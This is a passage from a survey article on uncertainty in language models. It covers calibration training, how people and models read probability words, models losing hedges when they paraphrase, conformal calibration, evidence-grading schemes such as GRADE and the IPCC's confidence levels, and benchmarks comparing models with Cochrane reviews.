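so a level that the model rarely states gets only a weak push, however good it is. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time on some type of problem but says "95%" in 99 of 100 responses and "30%" in the other. Under the squared-error penalty, the push toward "30%" is about 25 times weaker than if the model said each half the time.

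When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not improve. Accuracy was 39 points lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but average confidence was only about 10 points lower.

To fix this, they added a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning, in which the model imitates examples that cover the whole range of confidence. They sampled 50 responses to each question and set each response's confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and that response's own result, counted as 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the right ones get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%, so the targets still average 60%. They used equal numbers of examples at each target level and did not train the model to imitate the reasoning in wrong responses.

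With this preparation, RLCR's ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on general questions. Its AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86 on mathematics and from 0.69 to 0.71 on general questions. Four other reinforcement learning methods also improved on both measures. The preparation alone was not enough, because without reinforcement learning it lowered the AUROC on general questions from 0.66 to 0.61.

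### An attempt to retrain Gemma 3 4B

A small experiment shows more starkly what happens without examples of low confidence. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried to teach Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to state in one response how often it would be right across ten. Before training, the model stated near-maximum confidence in 97.7% of its answers to trivia questions, with an AUROC of 0.55. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 questions, counted how many were right, and converted the count into a confidence target between 5% and 95%. He then trained the model on its most common answer to each question, paired with that target.

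The preregistered plan was to keep only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model wrong answers. This removed nearly all the low confidence targets. After training, the model still stated high confidence, its AUROC fell to 0.51, and its accuracy dropped from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under the preregistered rules, this result meant stopping.

Cacioli then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, which was not part of the plan. The AUROC rose to 0.77, while a control model trained on shuffled targets stayed at 0.50. But the model's reported confidence was now almost always 5% or 95%, probably because it had answered 85% of the training questions correctly in all ten attempts or in none. Answers given 5% confidence were right 22% of the time, and those given 95% were right 77% of the time. Accuracy again fell to about 50%. A linear probe on the original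 model's hidden states had done slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.81, without changing the answers.

Despite the paper's title, Cacioli based the confidence targets on how many of the model's answers were right according to an answer key, not on how consistent they were. If the model gave the same wrong answer ten times, the target was 5%. Measuring self-consistency would have made the target 95% and taught the model to be confident in the errors it repeats most.

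### Accuracy near the training data, consistency elsewhere

*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) examines whether a model learns to recognize its errors in general when its training data include wrong answers labelled as wrong. The study trained ten small open models to predict, before answering multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic, the probability they would give to the right option. The predictions came from a linear probe trained along with each model, not from confidence stated in text, and the retrained models could no longer answer questions. The results therefore concern what calibration training can extract from a model.

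On topics left out of training, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.73 with accuracy. The untrained models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04. Yax and colleagues then compared the predictions with a second quantity, output consistency:

consistency = 1 − H/ln M

Here M is the number of options and H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ is the entropy of the model's probabilities for them. Consistency is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it puts everything on one option, whether or not that option is correct. A model that gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three has a consistency of 0.88 and an accuracy of 0.01.

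On unfamiliar medical topics, the predictions of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). They never fell below 25%, the rate for random guessing, although the model did far worse than that on many questions because it reliably chose the same wrong option. In arithmetic, its predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

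The likely reason is that the arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, whereas medical test topics such as ophthalmology were new. Models trained on arithmetic went back to tracking consistency when Yax and colleagues tested them on science and medicine. Across 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the closer the prediction was to consistency and the further from accuracy. Models learned to track consistency early in training and accuracy only later.

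Yax and colleagues compare the first skill to noticing how settled one's own opinion is, which works on any subject. The second is more like learning someone's record from the outside. If you learn that a colleague is bad at long division, you can infer little about their knowledge of eye diseases.

### Errors that a model repeats

Confidence is hard to calibrate when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, for instance because its training text repeats the mistake. Such answers can be as consistent as correct ones, so consistency doesn't reveal the error. Calibration training can correct the model's confidence if it includes that question or very similar ones, but there are far too many such mistakes to label them all.

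A reward such as RLCR's can't avoid this, because p in the derivation is the chance of being right given everything the model can distinguish. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in a new field with equal firmness, and 80 answers are right and 20 are repeated errors. If nothing inside the model separates the two groups, the best it can do is state 80% confidence in every answer, which is calibrated but doesn't help anyone find the errors. If only half of its firm answers are right in the next field, stating 80% there would be overconfident.

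It is less clear how often a model has no internal signal that separates repeated mistakes from correct answers. Yax and colleagues tested small models that answered without written reasoning. A stronger model might detect that a repeated mistake conflicts with other information it has learned, for example by calculating a date from two related events. It could also look the answer up. Both give the model new evidence about the answer, which a reward for honest confidence does not.

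## Expressing uncertainty in words

Calibration training usually rewards confidence stated as a number, but OpenAI's Model Spec asks assistants to express doubt by default in ordinary phrases such as "I think". Researchers call these phrases epistemic markers. For a marker to help a reader, the model has to choose one that fits its confidence, any later rewriting of the text has to preserve it, and the reader has to understand it roughly as the model uses it.

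### How people read probability words

People broadly agree on the order of probability words but disagree about which numbers they stand for. "Possible" has the widest spread of readings of any common probability word. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) uses a benchmark by Mosteller and Youtz, who pooled 20 studies covering 52 expressions. The average reading of "possible" in that benchmark is about 37%, but few people may read it that way, because the answers cluster near the bottom of the scale and near 50%. Presumably some people take the word to mean that something isn't ruled out, and others that it could go either way.

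The probabilities people assign to opposite terms don't add up to 100% either. In the pooled studies, the average readings of "likely" and "unlikely" total 85%. If "likely" meant 70%, "unlikely" would mean 15%, so "rain is unlikely" would imply an 85% chance of dry weather, while "it will likely stay dry" would imply only 70%.

Even the averages are rough. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled human readings of 115 phrases from several psychological studies that used different scales, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. "Very likely" averaged 85%, "likely" 66% and "I think" 63%. "Almost certain" and "absolutely certain" both averaged 92%, though hardly anyone would use the two interchangeably in one conversation.

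### Choosing the word

Models interpret these words much as people do. Petridis and colleagues gave 19 models eleven expressions, one at a time and without a surrounding sentence, and asked for a number from 0 to 100. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and gave almost exactly the same values for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". Their numbers for the other words tended to be higher than people's, with the largest difference for "possible" (51 for models and 37 for people). The difference seemed about two points larger for negative words such as "unlikely", but that could be chance.

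If a model writes "possible" to mean 51%, the average reader will take it to mean 37%. This assumes that the model uses the word the same way when writing as when reading, so the researchers also tested round trips. They gave a model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked in a separate query what number that word stood for. On average, GPT-5.5 returned a number within 4.5 points of the original, and GPT-5.4 within 5. A model that always answered 50 would be off by 25 on average, and four small models, including GPT-5.4 nano, did worse than that.

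The best models can therefore translate a probability into a suitable word. They are much worse at describing how firm the probability is, as Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil found in *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026). Their test imitates a forecasting system that gives a slightly different probability each time it runs. For each case they drew 100 probabilities from a Beta distribution, a standard family of curves over the range from 0 to 1. One parameter, m, sets where the curve peaks, and another, k, sets how tightly the numbers cluster around the peak:

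α = m(k − 2) + 1, β = (1 − m)(k − 2) + 1

Here α and β are the parameters of the Beta distribution. The peak m took ten values from 0.05 to 0.95, and k took ten values from 50 to 950. Nine models received the 100 numbers with a short context, such as flood prediction or a patient's risk of cancer. Each model chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the estimate was, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain".

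To score the choices, the researchers compared cases that a model had described with different phrases:

score = (pairs in the right order + ½ × ties) / all pairs

A pair is in the right order if the stronger phrase went with the higher m or, for the second list, the higher k. This extends the AUROC calculation from two groups to seven, so random choices would score about 0.5. The researchers then reduced the score of any model that left phrases unused.

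GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood, and its phrases matched published expert scales with an average error of 8 percentage points. It scored 0.37 for uncertainty, and no model exceeded 0.40. The models described nearly everything as "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain". Giving them m and k directly didn't help, so the difficulty was not in working out the statistics.

Some of this failure may come from the test itself. The formula for the Beta distribution implies that even the most spread-out cases had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points. A forecast of 45%, give or take 7 points, would be excellent in many fields, so "somewhat certain" is a reasonable description. A model that saw one case at a time also couldn't know that no other case was more uncertain. The likelihoods, by contrast, covered nearly the whole scale. Spread also depends on m, so k is an imperfect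 measure of it. When the researchers scored the same choices against the variance, GPT-5.4 rose to 0.57, still far below 0.96, and three other models passed 0.40.

The weakness matters most for claims that rest on thin or disputed evidence. "About as likely as not" fits both a coin toss and the plant extract with its one small trial. The estimate for the extract is much less firm, and only the phrase for uncertainty can convey that. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) keeps a separate confidence scale for a similar purpose. If a model writes "somewhat certain" in both cases, the reader can't tell which estimate is firmer. The dispute over the minimum wage is even harder to express because economists are split into two opposed camps. Every distribution in the test had a single peak, and neither list has a phrase for a distribution with two peaks.

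### Does a model use its own words consistently?

In ordinary use, a model has to put its own confidence into words without being given a probability. It might give those words unusual meanings, for example by writing "perhaps" whenever it is nearly sure. A reader could learn these meanings if the model used them consistently.

To test for this, Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, collected answers from 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They sampled further answers to each question and checked whether these contradicted the sentences in the original answer. A marker's value, for one model and one set of questions, is

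value = average, over sentences with the marker, of (1 − share of sampled answers that contradict the sentence)

This is a form of answer agreement, so a model can use its markers consistently and still be wrong. For new questions from the same set, the value predicted the model's agreement on individual sentences with an average error of between 0.08 and 0.16, depending on the model. Values from one set predicted agreement on another with an average error of between 0.12 and 0.29. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26. For several models, the values tended to be lower on sets where the model was less accurate, so "probably" may stand for less confidence when the subject is obscure than when it is familiar.

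Different markers also had similar values. Most models ranked their markers in a similar order across sets, but much of this agreement came from Liu and Cohan counting the absence of any hedge as a marker. Without that marker, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. Readers can therefore learn much less from a model's choice of hedge than from whether it hedges at all.

For each phrase, Duan and colleagues fitted the value that best predicted whether GPT-4o's answers containing it were correct. On one set of science questions, the fitted values were 68% for "almost certain", 36% for "very likely" and 0% for "likely". They interpret this as a difference between what GPT-4o and people mean by the words. But when Petridis and colleagues asked models, including GPT-4o, to give the numbers directly, the models ranked the phrases in the same order as people do. Sparse data may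 explain the odd fitted values, since three phrases share exactly 0.355 and another three share exactly 0.839. On grade-school mathematics problems, using fitted values instead of human readings of GPT-4o's markers still raised the AUROC from 0.41 to about 0.6.

### Keeping the word

Language models can drop appropriate hedges when they paraphrase or simplify a text. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a radiology report that listed a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for a feature on an X-ray. A small Qwen model's paraphrase attributed the feature to the disease without qualification.

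Five models rewrote 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. GPT-5.4 mini then compared each original with its rewrite, without labels showing which was which, and judged whether one expressed more certainty. The table gives the percentage of rewrites in which the certainty changed in either direction.

| | Science, paraphrase | Science, as news | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, simplified |
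|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

In most cases the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. But GPT-5.4 nano and Llama raised and lowered it about equally often on the scientific findings, and Llama lowered it more often than it raised it on the radiology sentences. Among equal numbers of cautious and confident scientific findings, most models strengthened 50% to 75% of the cautious ones and weakened 20% to 50% of the confident ones. So the general tendency to raise certainty isn't just a result of starting from cautious text, which has more room to become confident.

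Larger models weren't reliably better. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty in 56% of the news rewrites, and the full GPT-5.4 did so in 46%. But GPT-5.4 raised the certainty in only 15%, so most of its changes lowered it.

Many of the changes in certainty that GPT-5.4 mini counted are probably slight, because people often disagree about which of two sentences is more certain. When 129 people judged a sample of 240 pairs, their agreement was low (0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). GPT-5.4 mini is still a reasonable judge, since it matched the group's average judgment better than a typical participant did. By the same method, published news versions of the scientific findings differed in certainty from the originals in 24% of cases, though the journalists were not trying to preserve the wording.

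Repeated paraphrasing can make the problem worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase, and 40% after five rounds in which it paraphrased its previous output. On the scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round. This loss of uncertainty also matters when software saves a model's summaries as memory for later conversations.

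Explicit instructions only partly solve this problem. When Belem and colleagues added instructions to preserve the meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the original level of certainty, the share of news rewrites that altered certainty fell from 64% to 42%. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common, which removes the bias on average, but each altered sentence still misstates the certainty of the original.

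The cause is unclear. In the rewriting experiment, a model's belief in a scientific claim had almost no correlation with how it changed the claim's certainty, so models don't seem to simply strengthen claims they believe and weaken those they doubt. However, an earlier study by Belem's group, which Petridis and colleagues cite, found that models read the same probability word as a higher number when it was attached to a statement they believed.

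### Effects on readers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues compared models' confidence in their answers with the confidence of people who read them. According to Petridis and colleagues, people systematically overestimated the accuracy of the unaltered answers, and longer explanations made them more confident whether or not the answers were more accurate. The gap narrowed when Steyvers's group reworded the explanations to reflect the models' internal confidence.

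A small label has a much weaker effect. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 US adults one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Half the answers were wrong, and the wrong medical answer gave a starting dose for a blood-pressure drug that was five times too high. Some screenshots had no indicator, while others had a high or low confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), icons for sources, or icons with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree".

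On a five-point scale of perceived accuracy, participants rated answers marked as high confidence 3.77 on average and those marked as low confidence 3.62. They also had trouble spotting errors on their own, rating right answers 3.78 on average and wrong ones 3.63 across all conditions. After the researchers revealed whether the answer was correct, the type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect on trust, but correctness had a very large one.

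This result does not show that confidence indicators are useless. An indicator adds no useful information once people know that an answer is wrong. The researchers also assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right, and each participant saw only one example, so nobody could learn whether the indicator was reliable. The experiment measured first impressions, and people who use an assistant every day might learn to rely on a good indicator or ignore a bad one.

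Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight users, aged 16 to 29, and found that they understood confidence in very different ways. Some took a percentage as the chance the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or as how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

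Some answers mislead because they omit a condition. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. It graded repeated answers to 22 questions, partly on whether the chatbot communicated uncertainty and acknowledged its limitations. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the core misinformation surrounding the more sensitive topics. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, or described rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Readers of such answers need to know that the rule applies in England, or that it was correct as of last year, and adding "probably" wouldn't tell them that.

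In a separate exercise, Full Fact asked chatbots about claims it was about to publish fact-checks on. Grok, xAI's chatbot, wrongly identified an AI-generated picture of burning ambulances as a real scene from an arson attack. A hedge would at least have given the reader a reason to check.

### Making the claim less specific

A model can also handle uncertainty by making a less specific claim. Someone who isn't sure that the Suez Canal opened in 1869 can say without hedging that it opened in the 1860s. Conformal linguistic calibration, which Zhengping Jiang, Anqi Liu and Benjamin Van Durme proposed in 2025, makes a claim vaguer until it is reliable enough. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses questions with known answers to provide a guarantee about new ones.

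In a simplified example with invented figures, the system asks a model 20 times what year a canal opened. Twelve answers are 1869, 15 fall in the late 1860s, 19 fall in the 1860s and all 20 fall in the nineteenth century. These four possible claims cover 60%, 75%, 95% and 100% of the answers. The system then makes the most specific claim whose coverage exceeds a set threshold. With a threshold of 90%, it writes that the canal opened in the 1860s.

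The threshold comes from n questions with known answers. For each question, the developer records the coverage of the broadest claim that is still false, or 0 if even the most specific claim is true. If the system should be wrong at most a fraction a of the time, the threshold is the value in position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉

when the recorded values are sorted from lowest to highest, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 99 questions and a = 0.1, it is the 90th value. If new questions resemble the old ones, the chosen claims will then be true at least 90% of the time on average.

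The threshold also rises when the model confidently repeats a mistake, such as giving the same wrong year in all 20 answers to one of the known questions. If this happened on too many of those questions, the system could not safely say anything.

This approach works better for dates and quantities, which can easily be stated less precisely, than for disputes. Economists on both sides might accept that the effect of a minimum wage depends on its level, but a reader told only that would not learn that they disagree about moderate increases.

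### Numbers or words

Words are easy to read, but their meaning varies from person to person, and the models' own hedges are hard to tell apart. Numbers remove some of this ambiguity, but Cerda-Mardini and colleagues point out that people who are less comfortable with numbers often misread them, and that many doctors also struggle with risk estimates. In the interviews by Warren and colleagues, most participants preferred percentages to labels, especially for medical questions, though some found the percentages vague because nothing explained what they measured. In the experiment, percentages produced the lowest initial trust. Lower trust isn't necessarily a drawback, since the goal is for trust to match accuracy, which the experiment wasn't designed to test.

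Whether a model expresses uncertainty in numbers or words should depend on what the reader has to do. A pharmacist who double-checks any answer with less than a 95% chance of being right needs a number, because "very likely" could mean more or less than 95%. A number is also necessary when a program routes doubtful answers to a person. Someone choosing a film needs only "I think". For most readers in between, a model could use a few phrases with clearly different meanings and add the number in brackets, as in "unlikely (about 15%)". This would also reduce the confusion over "possible".

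Saying what the number refers to also helps. The interviewees were unsure what "85% confident" meant, whereas "about 17 in 20 answers like this one turn out to be right" has only one natural reading, though someone must first check that it is true. For the plant extract, adding "based on one trial of forty patients" to "about 50%" takes only a few words and lets the reader judge how easily the estimate could change.

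## Stating how strong the evidence for a claim is

A phrase like "based on one trial of forty patients" describes evidence strength, which is how well the available studies support a claim. A claim can have strong evidence and still be false. In 2001, a randomized trial (one that assigns patients to treatments by chance) of about 1,500 intensive-care patients found that keeping blood sugar within a narrow range substantially reduced deaths, and many hospitals adopted the practice. In 2009, a trial about four times as large found slightly more deaths with it. A doctor who said in 2005 that the practice had fairly good evidence was right about the evidence, even though the practice probably did more harm than good. Similarly, a plant extract may well shorten migraines even when the evidence that it does is weak, such as a single small trial.

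### How medicine and climate science rate evidence

Medical reviewers who use GRADE rate the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low certainty. Randomized trials start at high and observational studies at low. Reviewers lower the rating for any of five problems: flaws in how researchers ran the studies, conflicting results, patients or outcomes somewhat different from those in question, too little data, and signs that unfavourable results went unpublished. They can also raise it, for instance if an observational study finds a very large effect. The trial of the plant extract would start at high, but forty patients are so few that reviewers might lower it two levels, to low. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), a review of ways to divide work among AI models, adapted GRADE's criteria to machine learning and rated all its comparisons of performance between families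 of methods as low or very low.

The scoring guide in *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) calls for wording that matches the level of certainty: a plain statement for high certainty, "probably" or "likely" for moderate, "may" or "might" for low, and "very uncertain" for very low. The evidence on the extract is of low certainty, so an answer should say that the extract "may" shorten migraines.

Since 2010, the IPCC has instead judged how much good evidence there is (limited, medium or robust) and how far the sources agree (low, medium or high). It combines the two judgments into one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. GRADE counts conflicting results as one possible flaw among five, whereas the IPCC gives agreement equal standing with evidence. But a claim with a few studies that all agree and a claim with many studies that conflict could both end up at medium confidence,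 so readers couldn't identify a dispute like the one over the minimum wage from the level alone.

### Can a probe recover evidence grades?

*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) tested whether 22 open models contain information about evidence strength that doesn't appear in their output. The models had 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and included medical and reasoning models. Tayebi Arasteh collected 45,134 short clinical claims from six public sources and converted the ratings of 20,611 of them to a four-level scale.

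For each model, Tayebi Arasteh trained a linear probe to predict a claim's grade from the hidden state at its last token. On 3,093 new claims, the probes did better than chance in every model, with a median AUROC of 0.718 (averaged over the four grades, each compared with the rest). Tayebi Arasteh also asked the models to grade the evidence themselves. The median model chose the right grade about 22% of the time, slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing. On average, the probes' accuracy was 25 points higher than the models' own accuracy without examples in the prompt (excluding six models that gave no usable grades) and 27 points higher than their accuracy with eight examples.

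This gap in accuracy is less impressive than it looks. "Low" was the correct grade for 49% of the test claims, so answering "low" every time would have beaten the median probe, which got 47% right. The probes had learned how common each grade was from over 14,000 graded claims. The models saw at most eight examples, two per grade, which did not show that "low" was so common.

Rank correlation is a fairer comparison because it depends only on how the claims are ordered. The probes' scores had a median correlation of 0.34 with the true grades. The stated grades had a median correlation of −0.03 without examples and 0.08 with them, so they contained almost no information about the true grades.

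But those grades are a doubtful measure of evidence strength. About 96% of them come from Trialstreamer, a database that automatically estimates the risk of bias in individual trials. Tayebi Arasteh graded roughly the best quarter of these trials as moderate, the middle half as low and the rest as very low. A model given one sentence about a trial's findings can hardly predict how the trial ranks against the others in the database.

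About three-quarters of the 513 claims graded "high" describe medical practices that later trials overturned. Tayebi Arasteh gave these claims the grade they apparently had before those trials. A model could reasonably rate the evidence as weak because of the later trials, but that answer would be marked wrong.

### What the probe was reading

The probes seem to have relied mostly on vocabulary. A classifier that used only the frequencies of words and letter sequences in each claim had an AUROC of 0.789, higher than the probe on any model. Adding hidden states to this classifier's score didn't improve the result for any of the 22 models. After Tayebi Arasteh adjusted for the word-based score, the correlation between the probes' scores and the true grades was only 0.11 and not statistically significant in any model.

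The probes still did 11 points better than a classifier based on claim length, hedging and how common the words were. They also stayed above chance, with a median AUROC of 0.60, when all the claims came from one source.

A general representation of evidence strength should carry over from one rating system to another. To test this, Tayebi Arasteh trained probes on two of the three rating systems in the data and tested them on the third. The AUROC fell to 0.52, no better than with shuffled labels. On clinical topics left out of training, the median AUROC was 0.58, with a range from 0.39 for excessive alcohol use to 1.00 for cardiovascular disease. The highest scores came from topics where nearly all the claims had the same source and similar grades, so the probe could score well by detecting the source.

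Two other results fit this explanation. The probe worked best on the smallest model, which presumably knows the least medicine. When Tayebi Arasteh steered six models along the direction that predicted the grade, their stated certainty changed no more than it did when they were steered along a random direction.

The results therefore don't establish that the models contain knowledge about the quality of evidence that is missing from their answers. A probe can pick up patterns in a claim's wording that the model doesn't associate with evidence. If trials of surgery tended to have a higher risk of bias, for example, a probe could learn to give any claim about surgery a low grade. The probes also fail Herrmann and Levinstein's condition that one reading method should work across subjects, and the steering experiment found no sign that the models use the signal.

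Tayebi Arasteh also reports that the hidden states represent evidence strength and truth separately. The direction for grade predicted whether a claim was true with an AUROC of 0.84 in the full data, but only 0.50 in a subset with equal numbers of true and false claims at each grade. This is weak evidence of separation because the high-grade and low-grade claims in the subset came largely from different sources, and a direction that only identified the source would also fail to predict truth.

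The probes may still help an editor who has time to check only some of a model's claims decide where to start. Tayebi Arasteh trained a version to flag claims with low or very low grades, and its median AUROC was 0.692.

The probes' probabilities aren't reliable as they stand, however. Weak claims made up 73% of the test set, so stating a 73% risk for every claim would give a Brier score of 0.20 (lower is better), while the probes scored between 0.2 and 0.3. A word-based classifier flags weak claims about as well and doesn't need access to the model's internals. Either tool would probably need new training examples for a different kind of text.

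### Guessing the IPCC's confidence levels

The IPCC prints its confidence levels after individual sentences, which makes them convenient for testing models. *CLIMATEX* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2023) collected 8,094 such sentences from the latest reports, removed the labels and asked models to guess them. The models chose from four levels, which excluded "very low" because the final reports almost never use it. On 300 test sentences, GPT-4 got 47% right when the prompt included four examples. Three people with no expertise in climate science got 36%. The models tended to rate low- and medium-confidence statements too high.

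GPT-4 may have succeeded partly by remembering its training data. GPT-3.5 distinguished the levels about twice as well in the one report published before its training data ended as in the two published later. However, the reports also cover different subjects, which could explain some of the difference.

The same researchers tested newer models in *Don't Think Twice!* (2025). Gemini 2.5 Pro got 48.7% right, barely more than GPT-4 had two years earlier. A small text classifier trained on the other sentences got 53.7%. OpenAI's o3 declined to label all 300 sentences at once and instead wrote a short program, which got 40.7% by assigning "high" to sentences with phrases like "very likely" and "low" to those with words like "unlikely". As with the clinical claims, wording alone reveals a good deal about the correct label.

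Lacombe and colleagues also varied how much Gemini 2.5 Flash could reason before answering. Its accuracy was 41.7% with no reasoning, peaked at 45.0% with a budget of up to 192 tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. Its average confidence rating was 6% higher than the experts' with no reasoning and 21% higher at 384 tokens. On a second task, guessing how a cancer agency had classified substances, reasoning reduced accuracy from 66.9% to 62.4%.

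The researchers conclude that longer reasoning consistently impairs calibration, by which they mean agreement with the experts' labels. This conclusion is too broad to draw from one model. With 300 sentences, each accuracy figure on the climate task has a margin of error of more than five percentage points, and accuracy on that task recovered at the largest reasoning budget. The newest models in the study were Gemini 2.5 and o3, so the study is weak evidence about how much the leading models of late 2026 benefit from reasoning on this task.

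Web search had a much larger effect, raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues take this to mean that models mainly lack access to evidence. But the IPCC reports are online, with the labels printed after the sentences, so the model may have looked up the answers.

### Matching systematic reviews

In a systematic review, researchers gather all the studies on a question and judge what they show together. Cochrane, a non-profit, is the best-known publisher of medical reviews. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) took 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews and gave 24 models the studies the reviewers had used. The models had to classify an outcome as higher, lower or no different with a treatment, or answer "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data". The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers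 on 62% of questions, and GPT-4.1 matched them on 60%.

Accuracy rose with the certainty of the evidence, and every model did poorly when the right answer was "uncertain effect". The models rarely chose that answer and often confused it with "no difference". One question was whether daily testing of pupils exposed to COVID-19 led to more infections than sending them home for ten days. The reviewers judged the effect uncertain because many staff test results were missing and the estimate was imprecise. All 24 models got this wrong. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference", citing a ratio of symptomatic infections of 0.96 with a confidence interval from 0.75 to 1.22. That interval runs from a quarter fewer infections to about a fifth more, so the study hadn't shown that the rates were the same.

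The models did better on "insufficient data", which applied when no study had enough data on the outcome to analyse. A model can often identify these cases because the relevant result is missing from the text, whereas "uncertain effect" requires it to judge that a reported result isn't good enough.

The test may exaggerate the models' reluctance to express uncertainty. The question was whether an outcome was "higher, lower, or the same", and the basic prompt didn't explain the difference between the two uncertain answers. When Polzak and colleagues also prompted models to assess each study's design and level of evidence, accuracy still depended on the certainty of the evidence, and DeepSeek V3's overall accuracy dropped by nearly 20 points. However, the scoring was lenient about hedging. A review's finding that a treatment "may reduce" an outcome counted as "lower", so a model could get full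 marks on many low-certainty questions without hedging.

In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) examined how readily models accept implausible evidence. They took 203 of the same questions, all with definite answers, and replaced the treatment in both the question and the studies with something absurd or dangerous, such as a bowling ball or heroin. Nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly gave the answers that the original studies supported. Even with a prompt that encouraged scepticism, no model's rate of "uncertain" answers rose by more than 13 points on average. Reporting what the supplied studies found is part of the task, but a human reviewer would question studies reporting that bowling balls had treated an illness.

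### Tests from 2026

More recent tests require AI systems to find the evidence themselves. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, asked eight systems to answer the questions behind 268 recent Cochrane reviews by searching the web, with the reviews themselves blocked. They split each answer into separate facts and compared these with the review. The score, called F1, combines precision P (how well the answer's facts match the review) and recall R (the share of the review's conclusions that the answer covers):

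F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

The best of the eight, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, scored 0.34. GPT-6.1 Sol, tested later, scored 0.41. A conclusion counted as covered only if the answer expressed it with the same degree of certainty as the review, so a missing hedge could lower the score. Leaving out a side effect or adding a correct fact that wasn't in the review could also lower it, and the overall score doesn't separate these causes. Jung and colleagues read 20 records of the systems' work and found that 18 contained errors in combining the evidence. Some answers overstated the certainty of findings that the reviewers had called "very uncertain".

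Gumus scored certainty separately, using 65 questions from Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026 and four open models that could search medical databases. When the models were free to find the review, they gave a certainty level within one step of the reviewers' in at least 96% of attempts. But in 19% to 33% of attempts, depending on the model, the wording of the finding didn't fit the reviewers' level. In 78% of these cases, the wording was too strong. A typical answer gave the certainty as low but then stated without a hedge that the treatment "makes little or no difference".

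Models got the wording wrong most often when the evidence was of low certainty, which is when a hedge matters most. This happened in 48% of those attempts, compared with 10% when certainty was high. When models had read the review, 18% of their answers still worded the finding too strongly. This resembles the loss of hedges that Belem's group found when models paraphrased scientific findings.

When Gumus hid the reviews, the models had to judge the certainty themselves, and they were often too cautious. Of 17 poor answers examined, ten gave a lower certainty than the reviewers had, and only two mainly overclaimed. This suggests that the models' accuracy in naming the certainty level came largely from copying it from the reviews.

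These results come from a small test that included no leading commercial models. AI models did the grading, and no physician has yet checked the grades. A second AI grader found nearly the same rate of wording errors, but both graders used the same strict rule. Physicians might be more lenient and accept an unhedged "little or no difference" as a fair summary of low-certainty evidence.

If the rule is right, this error should be easier to fix than a poor judgment of the evidence. The certainty level determines which words are suitable, so software could check the wording against the level and flag for correction any answer that rates the certainty as low but leaves out "may".

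## Reporting disagreement among experts and sources

A rating such as "moderate certainty" leaves out who disagrees about a claim and why.

### What a good report contains

A good report of a dispute gives the positions, who holds them and on what grounds, how common each is among people who have studied the question, and what would settle it. An answer about the minimum wage could say that many labour economists think moderate rises eliminate few or no jobs, mainly because studies comparing neighbouring counties across a state border find little effect on employment. Others think neighbouring counties make a poor comparison and, using different methods, find job losses among teenagers and other low-paid workers. A survey of economists would show how many hold each view. The answer could add that a new study might settle the matter if both sides had accepted its method in advance.

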